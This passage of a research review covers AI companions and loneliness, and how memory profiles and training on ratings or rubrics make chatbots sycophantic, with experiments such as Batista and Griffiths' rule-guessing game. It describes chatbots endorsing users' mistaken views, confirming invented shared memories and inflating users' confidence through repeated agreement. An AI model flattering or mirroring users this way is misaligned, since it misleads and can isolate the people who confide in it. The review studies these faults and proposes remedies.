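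The effect on loneliness was very small, with a standardised coefficient of −0.03 for each two-week interval, and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, so a result this close to the threshold could easily be due to chance. The app had no detectable effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress. Students on the waiting list had nothing new to do, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in something and expecting it to help. The two lead researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and De Freitas, another researcher on the trial, advises the company and owns shares in it.

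The choice of comparison group may explain much of the disagreement between trials. Companions did no better than writing a sentence a day in a journal or, in Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, playing word games. Flourish did better than a waiting list, which is easier to beat. Every group in the MIT and OpenAI trial used a chatbot. But no trial that included a group without a chatbot found that companions made people lonelier, and the month-long British trials did not find that a warmer manner affected social health.

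### A year of companion use

Evidence about longer periods comes from panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly without assigning them to groups. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

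Folk and Dunn looked at whether loneliness predicted later chatbot use and whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

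Dunn's explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* is that a general sense of connection is part of how people see themselves and changes slowly, while feelings of isolation respond sooner. That is plausible, but a single question is also a less reliable measure than several combined. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions. The finding that loneliness leads to chatbot use is the better supported of the two because it appeared on both measures.

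Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how willing they were to confide in them. They also measured wellbeing with six questions, one of them about loneliness.

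People who used Character.AI intensively at the start of a study tended to still do so a year later, and were also more likely to use it for companionship. Use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing at the end, but people who were still heavily engaged at the end had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for starting wellbeing. The heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and Zhang and colleagues propose that companion use lowers wellbeing by reducing this contact.

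Using Character.AI one standard deviation more intensively is associated with spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each standard deviation of that time goes with about 0.14 standard deviations of wellbeing. The path from heavier use through reduced contact to lower wellbeing is the product of the two, 0.02 standard deviations, or a few hundredths of a point on the study's seven-point scale. Zhang and colleagues estimate the rest of the link between use and lower wellbeing at 0.06, about three times as large, although they conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link. The 0.06 estimate fell just short of statistical significance, which doesn't show that the true value is zero.

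The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with the final measures of chatbot use and wellbeing. If a woman's closest friend moved abroad two months before that survey, she would see fewer people, feel worse and perhaps talk to a chatbot more. Her answers would look the same as if the chatbot had displaced time with other people. Zhang and colleagues also estimated what people's use might have been at points between the two surveys. The link with wellbeing remained, but it was weaker when the estimate was closer to use at the start. This would be expected if unhappiness were driving recent use, although recent use may simply matter more than use a year earlier.

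Finally, 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who came back had been less happy at the start and had used Character.AI less intensively. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could use only what they knew about the people who left. If users who made new friends lost interest in both the app and the surveys, the study would have missed some of the best outcomes.

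In a study of 1,131 Character.AI users, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, the same group had already found a link between heavier use and lower wellbeing. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports that wellbeing was lower among people who chatted more often and shared more personal information. Confiding usually builds intimacy between people, but it may do less good when the listener has no life to share in return. However, people with more troubles also have more to confide, and in the experiment where some participants discussed their feelings, those participants felt better afterwards. That experiment assigned the topic at random, so it is better evidence about the immediate effect of confiding, but it doesn't show the effect of confiding in the same chatbot for a year.

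### How relief and loneliness can go together

An AI companion could relieve loneliness every evening, and its use could still be more common among lonely people a year later. The simplest reason is that the relief is temporary and lonely people keep coming back for it. Similarly, people who often take painkillers have more headaches than people who don't, even when each pill works and does no harm.

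Relieving loneliness now may cause more of it later. The discomfort of loneliness pushes people to seek company, so if a chatbot removes that discomfort, its user has less reason to call a friend. Suppose a man's loneliness is 40 out of 100 each evening, and talking to his AI companion lowers it to 34 until the next day. Because he feels better, he also skips one phone call a week to a friend, and each missed call raises his usual level by half a point. After 12 weeks he starts each evening at 46 and finishes at 40, which means he is as lonely after talking to the companion as he used to be before. Yet a researcher who measured his loneliness before and after any single session would still record a benefit of six points.

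These invented numbers show why before-and-after measurements cannot rule out harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a similar cycle, in which people with few social ties turn to AI companions, spend less time with others and become lonelier. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are better than nothing for someone who is starving, but says chatbots should not replace "better forms of social nourishment".

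### Do lonely people simply choose companions?

The rival explanation for the link between companion use and loneliness is that companions do not make anyone lonelier and lonely people are just more likely to use them. There is good evidence for the second claim. Loneliness came before chatbot use on both of Folk and Dunn's measures. In the earlier Character.AI study, people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of app-store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT.

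In Folk and Dunn's study, greater chatbot use preceded greater isolation, but a third factor might have caused both, such as a divorce that first drove people to a chatbot and later left them isolated. Folk and Dunn checked for such events, including breakups, moving home and becoming a parent, and found that none of them led to more chatbot use four months later. That makes the most obvious third factors less likely. But a list of major events would not include slower changes, such as drifting apart from friends, and a survey four months later might not capture chatbot use that lasted only a few weeks after a breakup.

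Randomised trials avoid the problem of who chooses a companion, and they have found no increase in loneliness. This is only weak evidence that companions don't displace time with other people, because the trials were short and most required only a few minutes of use a day. They provide little evidence about someone who chats for three hours every night and gives up most of the time in which she could see friends.

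Even then, the effect depends on what the companion replaces. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness, the most popular answers were social media and YouTube. Someone who spends an hour with a companion instead of watching videos loses no time with other people. Zhang and colleagues measured how much time people spent with others but not what they would have done without the chatbot, so we can't tell from their study whether it replaced human contact or something like videos.

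The association between companion use and loneliness over a year probably arises mostly because lonely people turn to companions. The evidence that companions also make people lonelier comes from one of two measures in an exploratory study and a small association in a study that lost most of its participants. The trials are reasonably reassuring about light use. It remains plausible that companions displace time with other people among those who use them for hours a day, and hardly any studies have tested this with random assignment. That risk is enough reason to look for designs that would reduce it without taking away the comfort companions provide.

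### Designs that lead towards other people

A companion can help someone rehearse a conversation they are putting off. A man who has to tell his sister that he cannot lend her money again could practise what to say first and hear a few ways she might respond. The Association for Psychological Science describes a 2026 experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to go on to have the conversation.

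Chatbots' positivity did not affect how people rated the real conversations, which suggests that rehearsing with an agreeable AI doesn't set people up for disappointment. Dunn thinks rehearsal mainly helps people work out how to begin. If so, a companion doesn't need to imitate the sister very well, and it could end the rehearsal once the man knows what his first sentence will be.

That comparison shows that preparing helps, but it doesn't show that preparing with an AI is better than preparing another way. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) compared a purpose-built AI coach, ChatGPT and a written handbook among 267 people. The coach reduced fear the most, but the handbook was easier to use and left people feeling more empowered. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* describes a trial with 258 people who had a conflict in their relationship.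 Half discussed it with a chatbot called Amanda and half did a writing exercise, with no clear difference in results. A handbook or a writing exercise may therefore be just as good for people willing to use one. But a companion can help some people who would never pick up a handbook, because they already talk to it every night.

Companions can also prompt users to contact friends, as Flourish does. Cachia and colleagues suspect that such real-world actions produced part of the app's benefit. But the trial tested the whole app at once, including chats, breathing exercises and weekly summaries, so it cannot show whether the prompts had any effect. Schöne, Salecha and colleagues came closer to isolating one kind of prompt in *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*. They tested four chatbots with 2,922 people, and one chatbot encouraged participants to express gratitude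 towards a friend or relative. Cachia and colleagues describe the results as short-term gains in wellbeing, measured at a single point in time. To learn whether a prompt increases contact, researchers would need to compare the same companion with and without it and count how often users saw or called someone in the following weeks.

The wording of a prompt to contact other people matters. "Why not call a friend?" is painful to read for someone who has no friends. If the user mentioned a chatty neighbour last week, the companion could ask about the neighbour instead. Li gives similarly modest advice to people who feel cut off, suggesting that they reach out to a classmate, a neighbour or a barista. The prompt should also be easy to decline, since a user may have good reasons to avoid a particular person.

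Flourish also rewards users with badges and a streak counter and can send them daily reminders. These features closely resemble the gamification that Raedler and colleagues warn about. The app therefore encourages people to go out while also giving them a reason to return to their phones. A designer could reduce this conflict by having the streak count days when the user spent time with someone instead of days when they opened the app. Users could falsely report spending time with others, but they would gain little by doing so.

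Another possibility is to have people use a companion together with another person. In September 2025, Flourish Science, the company behind the Flourish app, began a trial with a planned 2,500 students, registered as *Study of Student Flourishing*. One of its aims is to find out whether using the app with a human buddy works better than using it alone.

Zhang and colleagues go further and propose letting companions join conversations between partners, relatives or friends, where they could suggest activities or help people support each other. They did not test this. A companion in a family's group chat might remind everyone that a grandmother has a hospital appointment on Thursday, which might prompt her grandson to ring her. But if the companion sent her a good message itself, the rest of the family might not feel the need to. A trial would have to count the messages people send each other,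 because the extra messages in a busier group chat could all come from the AI. The companion would also need strict privacy rules, since it may have information about one member that the others do not.

The most direct approach is to introduce users to each other. The Canadian trial is the best evidence for it, because daily texts with an unfamiliar student reduced loneliness and a carefully designed chatbot did not. But those students were the same age, went to the same university and had met in a supervised room. A companion company would match strangers in different towns, some of them vulnerable, and would have to protect them from fraud and harassment. It would also help its customers need it less, which would probably reduce its revenue.

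## Memory and personalisation: how a companion comes to mirror one user

A companion needs a record of earlier conversations to ask a lonely user about the neighbour she mentioned last week. Such records make the companion more useful, but they also make it easier for it to agree with her. Although memory had little effect on attachment in the British trials, other experiments have found that it changes what a chatbot tells people, usually by making it more agreeable.

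### From a remark to a stored memory

Suppose a woman tells her companion that her sister is selfish and never helps with their mother. The companion replies that the sister has two small children and may be exhausted. Afterwards, a background language model picks out what seems worth keeping and writes, "Sister is selfish, doesn't help with mother." A month later, the woman asks whether to invite her sister for Christmas. The app places the stored line before her question, and the companion replies to both. Because the line leaves out the small children, the companion is more likely to treat the sister's selfishness as fact.

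*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general process. The system extracts memories from past conversations and stores them. When the user sends a query, the system retrieves the related memories, and the model generates its reply from the query and those memories. Consumer assistants often use a simpler design. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), hidden instructions extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that these assistants usually add the same set of memories to the start of every conversation. This set is a memory profile, a short summary of the user that the system writes and stores. In both designs, the model stays the same and only the text it receives changes.

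A stored belief can affect an answer even when the user doesn't mention it. For example, a user might tell the companion that her school taught her the Great Wall can be seen from space, then months later ask neutrally whether it can. When Xiang and colleagues put mistaken memories before factual questions, accuracy fell in all three models they tested, from 56% to 40% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A stored opinion can influence every later conversation until someone removes it, whereas ordinary sycophancy responds to an opinion in the current conversation.

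### What the summary leaves out

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view about science, medicine or morals. They then gave models either the whole conversation or the memories that a commercial system had extracted from it, and asked a question on the same subject. They measured how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation and between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time with extracted memories, depending on the memory system. On science and medicine, the rate averaged less than 4% with every memory system.

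The extracted memories mostly recorded what the user had said and left out the assistant's corrections. Models adopted the user's moral view most often with Mem0. They did so 43.7% of the time when the assistant had supported the view and almost as often, 42.1%, when it had criticised it. The rate dropped to 6.9% if the user had accepted the criticism.

The researchers also varied the text and the prompt around it separately. The table shows how often models switched to the user's view on the moral questions.

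| Text given to the model | Minimal prompt | Prompt normally used for memories |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the conversation with extracted memories added 10 to 15 percentage points, and the memory prompt added 4 to 9. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by changing what is stored and how it is presented. However, most people agree on the answers to the moral questions used, and users often ask companions about matters where there is no such agreement.

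### Agreement and perspective

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish two kinds of excessive mirroring, which can occur in the same reply. Agreement sycophancy mirrors a user's good opinion of herself through replies that are too agreeable or flattering, as when she asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister and the companion finds no fault with her. Perspective sycophancy mirrors her viewpoint. If she asks why families fall out over caring for parents, the companion may echo her view by blaming selfish siblings, even though it doesn't praise her.

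The researchers had 38 American college students send their everyday queries to a chatbot for two weeks, an average of 90 each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a memory profile summarising that history. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

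| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with whole history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the five models, a summary of the user increased agreement far more than the full record did, as in Bensal and colleagues' experiment. The summary came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the difference. GPT 5.1 shows that the increase isn't inevitable, although even without any context, 41% of its replies found no fault with the person.

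Agreement didn't seem to depend on knowing the user well. Unrelated conversations with no personal details also increased agreement in three models, by up to 15 points. In the two models the researchers checked, agreement didn't vary significantly with how accurately the model could describe the student's personality.

Perspective sycophancy depended on what the model could infer about the user. The students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Adding their conversation history made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, students rated the match a quarter to half a point higher than when it declined to guess. GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

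A user who confides in a companion every night for a year reveals much more than a student does in two weeks of queries, so the companion could probably infer more. However, Jain and colleagues built their own memory profiles because they couldn't test commercial products' memory features directly, and those features may work better or worse.

### Measuring inappropriate agreement

Sycophancy was easy to count in the Reddit conflicts because the person asking was always in the wrong. In ordinary conversation, agreement is often correct. A man who says he handled a difficult meeting well may be right, and if he is, a companion that agrees with him isn't flattering him.

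In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measure inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses what users claim, want or think of themselves when it should have corrected or questioned them. They use a language model as a grader. It classifies the user's claim as, for example, valid, mistaken, contested or a private experience that nobody else can check. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it if the claim needed a challenge and didn't get one. The grader matched the majority view of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

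The team used this grader to examine three possible sources of sycophancy: people's ratings, the criteria that automated judges use in training, and personalisation.

### Whether human raters teach flattery

Sycophancy is commonly explained as a result of training on people's ratings, which teaches chatbots to flatter. If this is right, the replies that raters choose should be more agreeable than the ones they reject, especially when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three public collections of people's choices between replies.

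In HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries to capture a wide range of values. In all three, the most common result was that the two replies were equally agreeable. The gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, for example, it was about 14 points in the first two collections and 4 in the third.

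These results weaken the common account, because raters mostly showed a mild preference for agreement, and much of that preference was justified. They also count against Knox and colleagues' view that even carefully curated ratings encourage sycophancy. Community Alignment showed almost no gap, which suggests that the choice of raters and instructions matters a good deal.

But Shapira and colleagues' formula shows that even a weak preference can have a large effect. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time. If a chatbot initially gave the more agreeable reply half the time, training on that preference with β at 5 would raise its rate to about 85%. The preference in Community Alignment would raise it to only 62%. This calculation is rough because it treats agreeableness as the only difference between replies. Some of the extra agreement would also be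 deserved. Still, Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a model often rewarded for agreeing with valid claims might learn to agree with invalid ones too, though they didn't train models on the collections to test this.

The evidence for the common account is stronger on the subjects people discuss with companions. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when people judge replies to their own messages, as Chatbot Arena voters do. But this is one category among many, and it may include little more than 100 comparisons.

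### How a grading rubric can reward agreement

Developers can also have a language model score replies during training, using written criteria called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-intentioned rubrics could produce sycophancy. From a list of 3,602 values, they chose 20 that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic replies, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for these values without mentioning sycophancy. Its rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

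The team trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasised one of these values or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% with the opposing ones. It was higher with the emphasising rubric for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The overall difference was only 1.7 points halfway through training and was still growing at the end.

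The experiment can't show how often rubrics have this effect, because the team deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. Twenty values chosen at random had mixed effects. But a company training a companion would almost certainly want it to be supportive. Its rubric could say that support includes kindly telling users when they are wrong, though the study did not test such wording.

### What a matching profile does

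For the personalisation part of the study, the team wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, each designed to invite agreement. They gave these to 14 models and varied what came before each message. The table shows how inappropriate agreement changed compared with when the models received the message alone. A token is a word or part of a word, so 32,000 tokens is roughly 24,000 words.

| Text before the message | Change (percentage points) |
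|---|---|
| Matching one-paragraph profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then 32,000 tokens of the same user's conversations | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then 32,000 tokens of science, mathematics and coding | +2.42 |
| Conversations containing personal material, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Science, mathematics and coding only | −1.45 |
| Another user's profile | little change |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect, so the increase came from the profile's contents. The team wrote each message with a particular fictional user in mind, and the matching profile may simply have contained more reasons to accept what that user said.

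The average is much smaller than the largest increases that Jain and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different situations. Jain and colleagues used ten conflicts in which the user was always at fault, and told the models to personalise. The messages in Meta's study covered facts, morals, self-image, the user's own work and the nature of AI. Neither study can show how often memory misleads people in daily use. Together they make it likely that a profile increases unwarranted agreement in most models, by an amount that depends heavily on the model.

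### Over-personalisation

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) groups three faults together as over-personalisation: sycophancy, bringing up personal details irrelevant to the question, and giving nearly the same reply to different questions. A companion with the second fault might explain internet security through recipes because the user likes cooking. One with the third might recommend a pottery class for boredom, stress and heartbreak alike.

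The benchmark has 1,700 test items built from the long conversation histories of 20 people. Hu and colleagues compared six models with and without memory, and every memory system they tried made over-personalisation worse. Adding memory lowered a model's score by 26.2% to 61.1%, and the more elaborate systems tended to do worse than simple retrieval. On questions unrelated to the user's life, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it.

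Part of the cause was that the systems retrieved memories even when none was relevant. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention here means the weight a model gives to each part of the text it is processing, which suggests what shaped the reply but doesn't prove it.

Some items tested whether a model would go along with a false memory, such as a holiday the user had never mentioned. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting these fell from 68 without memory to at most 27 with it. A companion that fails this test may confirm a shared past that never happened, which would be especially misleading in a relationship.

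A user profile can also make a model worse at understanding feelings. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested models on emotional questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. Adding a profile significantly changed the performance of 11 of 15 models, nearly always for the worse.

### The benefits of personalisation and its bounds

Removing all memory would avoid these faults, but users would lose a great deal. A widower would have to explain every evening that his wife has died. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists other benefits, such as help suited to a person's disability, dialect or level of knowledge. Personalisation can also correct a standard model's assumptions. For example, an earlier system prioritised Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

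The paper pairs these benefits with related risks. A system that meets a user's needs more accurately may make the user dependent on it, and one that respects the user's values may reinforce their prejudices. More empathetic conversations can encourage people to disclose more, which puts their privacy at greater risk.

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits on personalisation. The law forbids some personalisation outright, such as adapting a model to incite genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, for instance on extreme political views. Users may freely choose the rest, such as reading level, style and what the system remembers.

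This scheme suits content that harms other people, but it offers little guidance on a companion that mirrors its user too closely. No law forbids a companion from taking a woman's side against her sister, and the woman may want it to. That leaves the decision to a company that may profit from her attachment. The bounds for a companion therefore also need to cover which parts of a reply the user's profile may influence.

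### Choosing what to store and when to use it

One remedy is to store a short summary that keeps both the user's and the assistant's side of the conversation. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted memories with such summaries, models adopted the user's mistaken view on moral questions 12.8% of the time, down from 41.0%. The models also recalled facts slightly better. In the example of the sisters, the stored text would include the small children. The method can't yet update old summaries, so contradictions would build up in a companion that someone uses for years.

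Developers can also withhold memories from questions that don't need them. One crude method is to pass on only memories that closely resemble the question. When Pulipaka and colleagues made such a filter stricter, sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the share of cases in which the model failed to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. They had used a search to select test items that provoked failures, so these rates are higher than users would experience, but the trade-off between the two kinds of failure is clear.

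Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested a more selective gate. A language model labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and decides whether the question is objective or personal. The gate then keeps the memory, drops it or rewrites it with a note, such as "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact". The gate reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four small models tested. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% accuracy with the gate and 14% with no memories, partly because some tasks required memory. But when a memory conflicted with evidence the model had been given, three of the four models still followed the memory at least 80% of the time.

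Withholding the profile is therefore a sensible default for factual questions, provided the model still receives relevant facts such as an allergy. It is also sensible for contested public questions, because a model that doesn't know the user's politics can't mirror them. Withholding the profile would help less with most of what people ask a companion. For example, "Was I wrong to leave my sister's party early?" is contested and depends on personal history, so the companion needs the profile but should treat the user's opinions in it as opinions rather than facts.

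### Putting distance between profile and question

In Meta's study, putting 32,000 tokens between a profile and the question reduced the profile's effect by about half or more. Developers couldn't sensibly add that much filler to every conversation. In a companion, the intervening text would also be personal, and personal conversations increased inappropriate agreement even without a profile. Distance probably makes useful memories less effective too, though the study didn't test this.

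A user's profile may influence a companion most at the start of a new conversation, when it comes immediately before the first question. A developer who tested the companion only in long conversations could therefore underestimate its sycophancy.

### Letting users see and edit the profile

Jain and colleagues suggest, but did not test, displaying the memory profile at the top of the chat, marking which memories influenced each reply, and letting users decide how much the system personalises. These features would help users find mistakes and delete things they regret saying. Sycophancy dropped when users accepted a correction, which suggests that editing a profile could also work well for someone who has changed her mind.

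Letting users edit their profile would help less when they agree with a one-sided entry. A woman who believes her sister is selfish will read that line in her profile and leave it there. A better entry would record the source and the date: "In March, after an argument, she said her sister was selfish." She could still accept this as accurate, and the companion would have less reason to treat it as a settled fact. People rarely check settings, so how the system writes entries by default probably matters more than the ability to edit them.

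### Adapting the style but not the conclusions

A companion could use what it knows about someone to decide how to say something, without changing what it presents as true. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested whether models already do this. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models fictional user profiles and compared the replies with ones written without a profile. When users asked for personal advice, the personalised replies tended to be both more emotionally validating and more willing to question the user. A judge found the personalised reply more validating in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%.

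In debates, by contrast, personalised replies were more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs. During longer arguments, the model abandoned its position more often when the user's arguments drew on personal experience, but a profile alone didn't have this effect. A companion both gives advice and argues with users as a friend would, and users often support their opinions with stories from their own lives. It may therefore be firm when someone asks for advice but give way when the same person argues back.

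The rule also needs an exception, because some personal facts should change the conclusion. If the woman's sister has hit her, the companion should give different advice about Christmas. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that profiles relevant to the question could even improve factual answers. The rule could let a profile change a conclusion when it adds a fact that bears on the question, but not when it only reveals which answer the user would like. Developers could test this by asking the same question with two profiles that differ only in the user's opinions, then checking that the substance of the answers is the same, though the tone might differ.

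Even a companion that passed this test could mislead people. Kelley and Riedl point out that users may mistake a warm, hedged reply for agreement. "I can see why you're so hurt, and there may be more going on for her" contains a doubt about the woman's view of her sister, but she might remember only the first half. Adapting the style for her would then mean disagreeing plainly enough for her to notice.

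## The "echo chamber of one": what repeated agreement does to beliefs

A man suspects that a colleague is trying to push him out of his job. Every evening he tells his AI companion about that day's slights, and it agrees that they look deliberate. After a week he may be much surer, although he has learned nothing about what the colleague intends. Training on users' approval makes this kind of agreement likely, and a memory profile that records his suspicion makes it even more likely. In experiments, agreement has made people more certain of their opinions and less willing to make up after a quarrel. But several of those experiments used chatbots that researchers had told to agree, and ordinary chatbots have often had weaker effects.

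### From social media to "bubbles of one"

The phrase comes from the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview with Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn in May 2025. Maes said social media had already produced polarisation and information bubbles. She thought AI could go further and create "bubbles of one", in which a person hears only "their echo of a sycophant AI", becomes more extreme and ends up with a worldview nobody else shares. She was describing a possibility and had no study of it to report. Pataranutaporn suggested it might begin when someone who is sceptical of an idea hears it repeatedly and comes to believe it deeply.

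In an echo chamber of one, the user states an opinion, the AI repeats it back, and nobody else sees the conversation. Members of an echo chamber on social media may all be wrong together, but they also argue, leave and bring in claims from elsewhere, and outsiders can often read their posts.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, point out that search engines and social media feeds also differ from chatbots because they select from material that already exists. For example, someone who searches for "caffeine health risks" will find more alarming pages than someone who searches for "caffeine health effects". A chatbot can write new support for any belief, including one that nobody has held before.

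A chatbot is in one respect less closed than a group of like-minded people. It has learned from text by people of many opinions, and it can usually give the other side's case when a user asks. Its effect on users' beliefs therefore depends a lot on what it tells those who don't ask.

### How agreement becomes false evidence

Bayes' rule describes how much evidence should change a belief. It multiplies the odds that the belief is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

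Suppose the man is 60% sure about his colleague, or odds of 1.5 to 1. He treats each reply from his companion as the opinion of a new, independent observer who is right 80% of the time. Such an observer would agree with him 80% of the time if he were right and 20% of the time if he were wrong, so each agreement multiplies his odds by 4. After three agreements, his odds are 96 to 1, and he is 99% sure.

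Suppose a user is 60% sure of a belief, and his companion agrees with him. If the companion always agrees, it would have said the same thing had he been wrong. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is therefore 1, and he should still be 60% sure.

A warier man might assume that half the replies are automatic agreement and half are honest opinions. He would then expect agreement 90% of the time if he were right and 60% of the time if he were wrong, so each agreement multiplies his odds of being right by 1.5.

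| Agreements heard | Trusts every reply | Assumes half are automatic | Knows that all are automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 86% | 69% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 77% | 60% |
| 3 | 99% | 84% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99% | 60% |

If the man is partly suspicious, his confidence grows more slowly, but it still grows. After ten agreements he is as sure as the trusting man was after three. His arithmetic is correct in every column, and his only mistake is his assumption about where the agreement comes from.

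Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this. In their model, a user tells a chatbot what he currently believes, and the chatbot generates examples that would be typical if he were right. The user takes these for a fair sample of the world and updates his belief correctly on that assumption. The average belief across many such users doesn't change, but each user grows more certain. Imagine 100 people who all think a claim is 60% likely. Some will tell the chatbot they believe it and others will say they doubt it, and the chatbot will give each of them supporting examples. Eventually about 60 of them will be nearly certain that the claim is true and about 40 nearly certain that it is false. Their average belief is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing about whether the claim is true.

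### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a guessing game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. A natural guess is that the numbers go up by two, but the rule was only that all three were even. Participants stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in total.

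The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. One version chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and another chose sequences that contradicted it, such as 2, 8, 14. A third worked through a list of random even numbers. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
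|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradicting the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Fitting the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |

The default chatbot had about the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Another version, which praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about sequences, had a discovery rate of 11.8%. A chatbot can apparently mislead people through its choice of examples without flattering them.

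The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming sequences than with contradicting ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The large gap between the default chatbot and random sequences came from an exploratory comparison. The game is also abstract, and people might mind being wrong about a colleague more than being wrong about even numbers.

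### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

Every sequence in that game followed the true rule, so the chatbot raised people's confidence in wrong answers without giving them any false examples. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test how far truthfulness would protect users over a long conversation.

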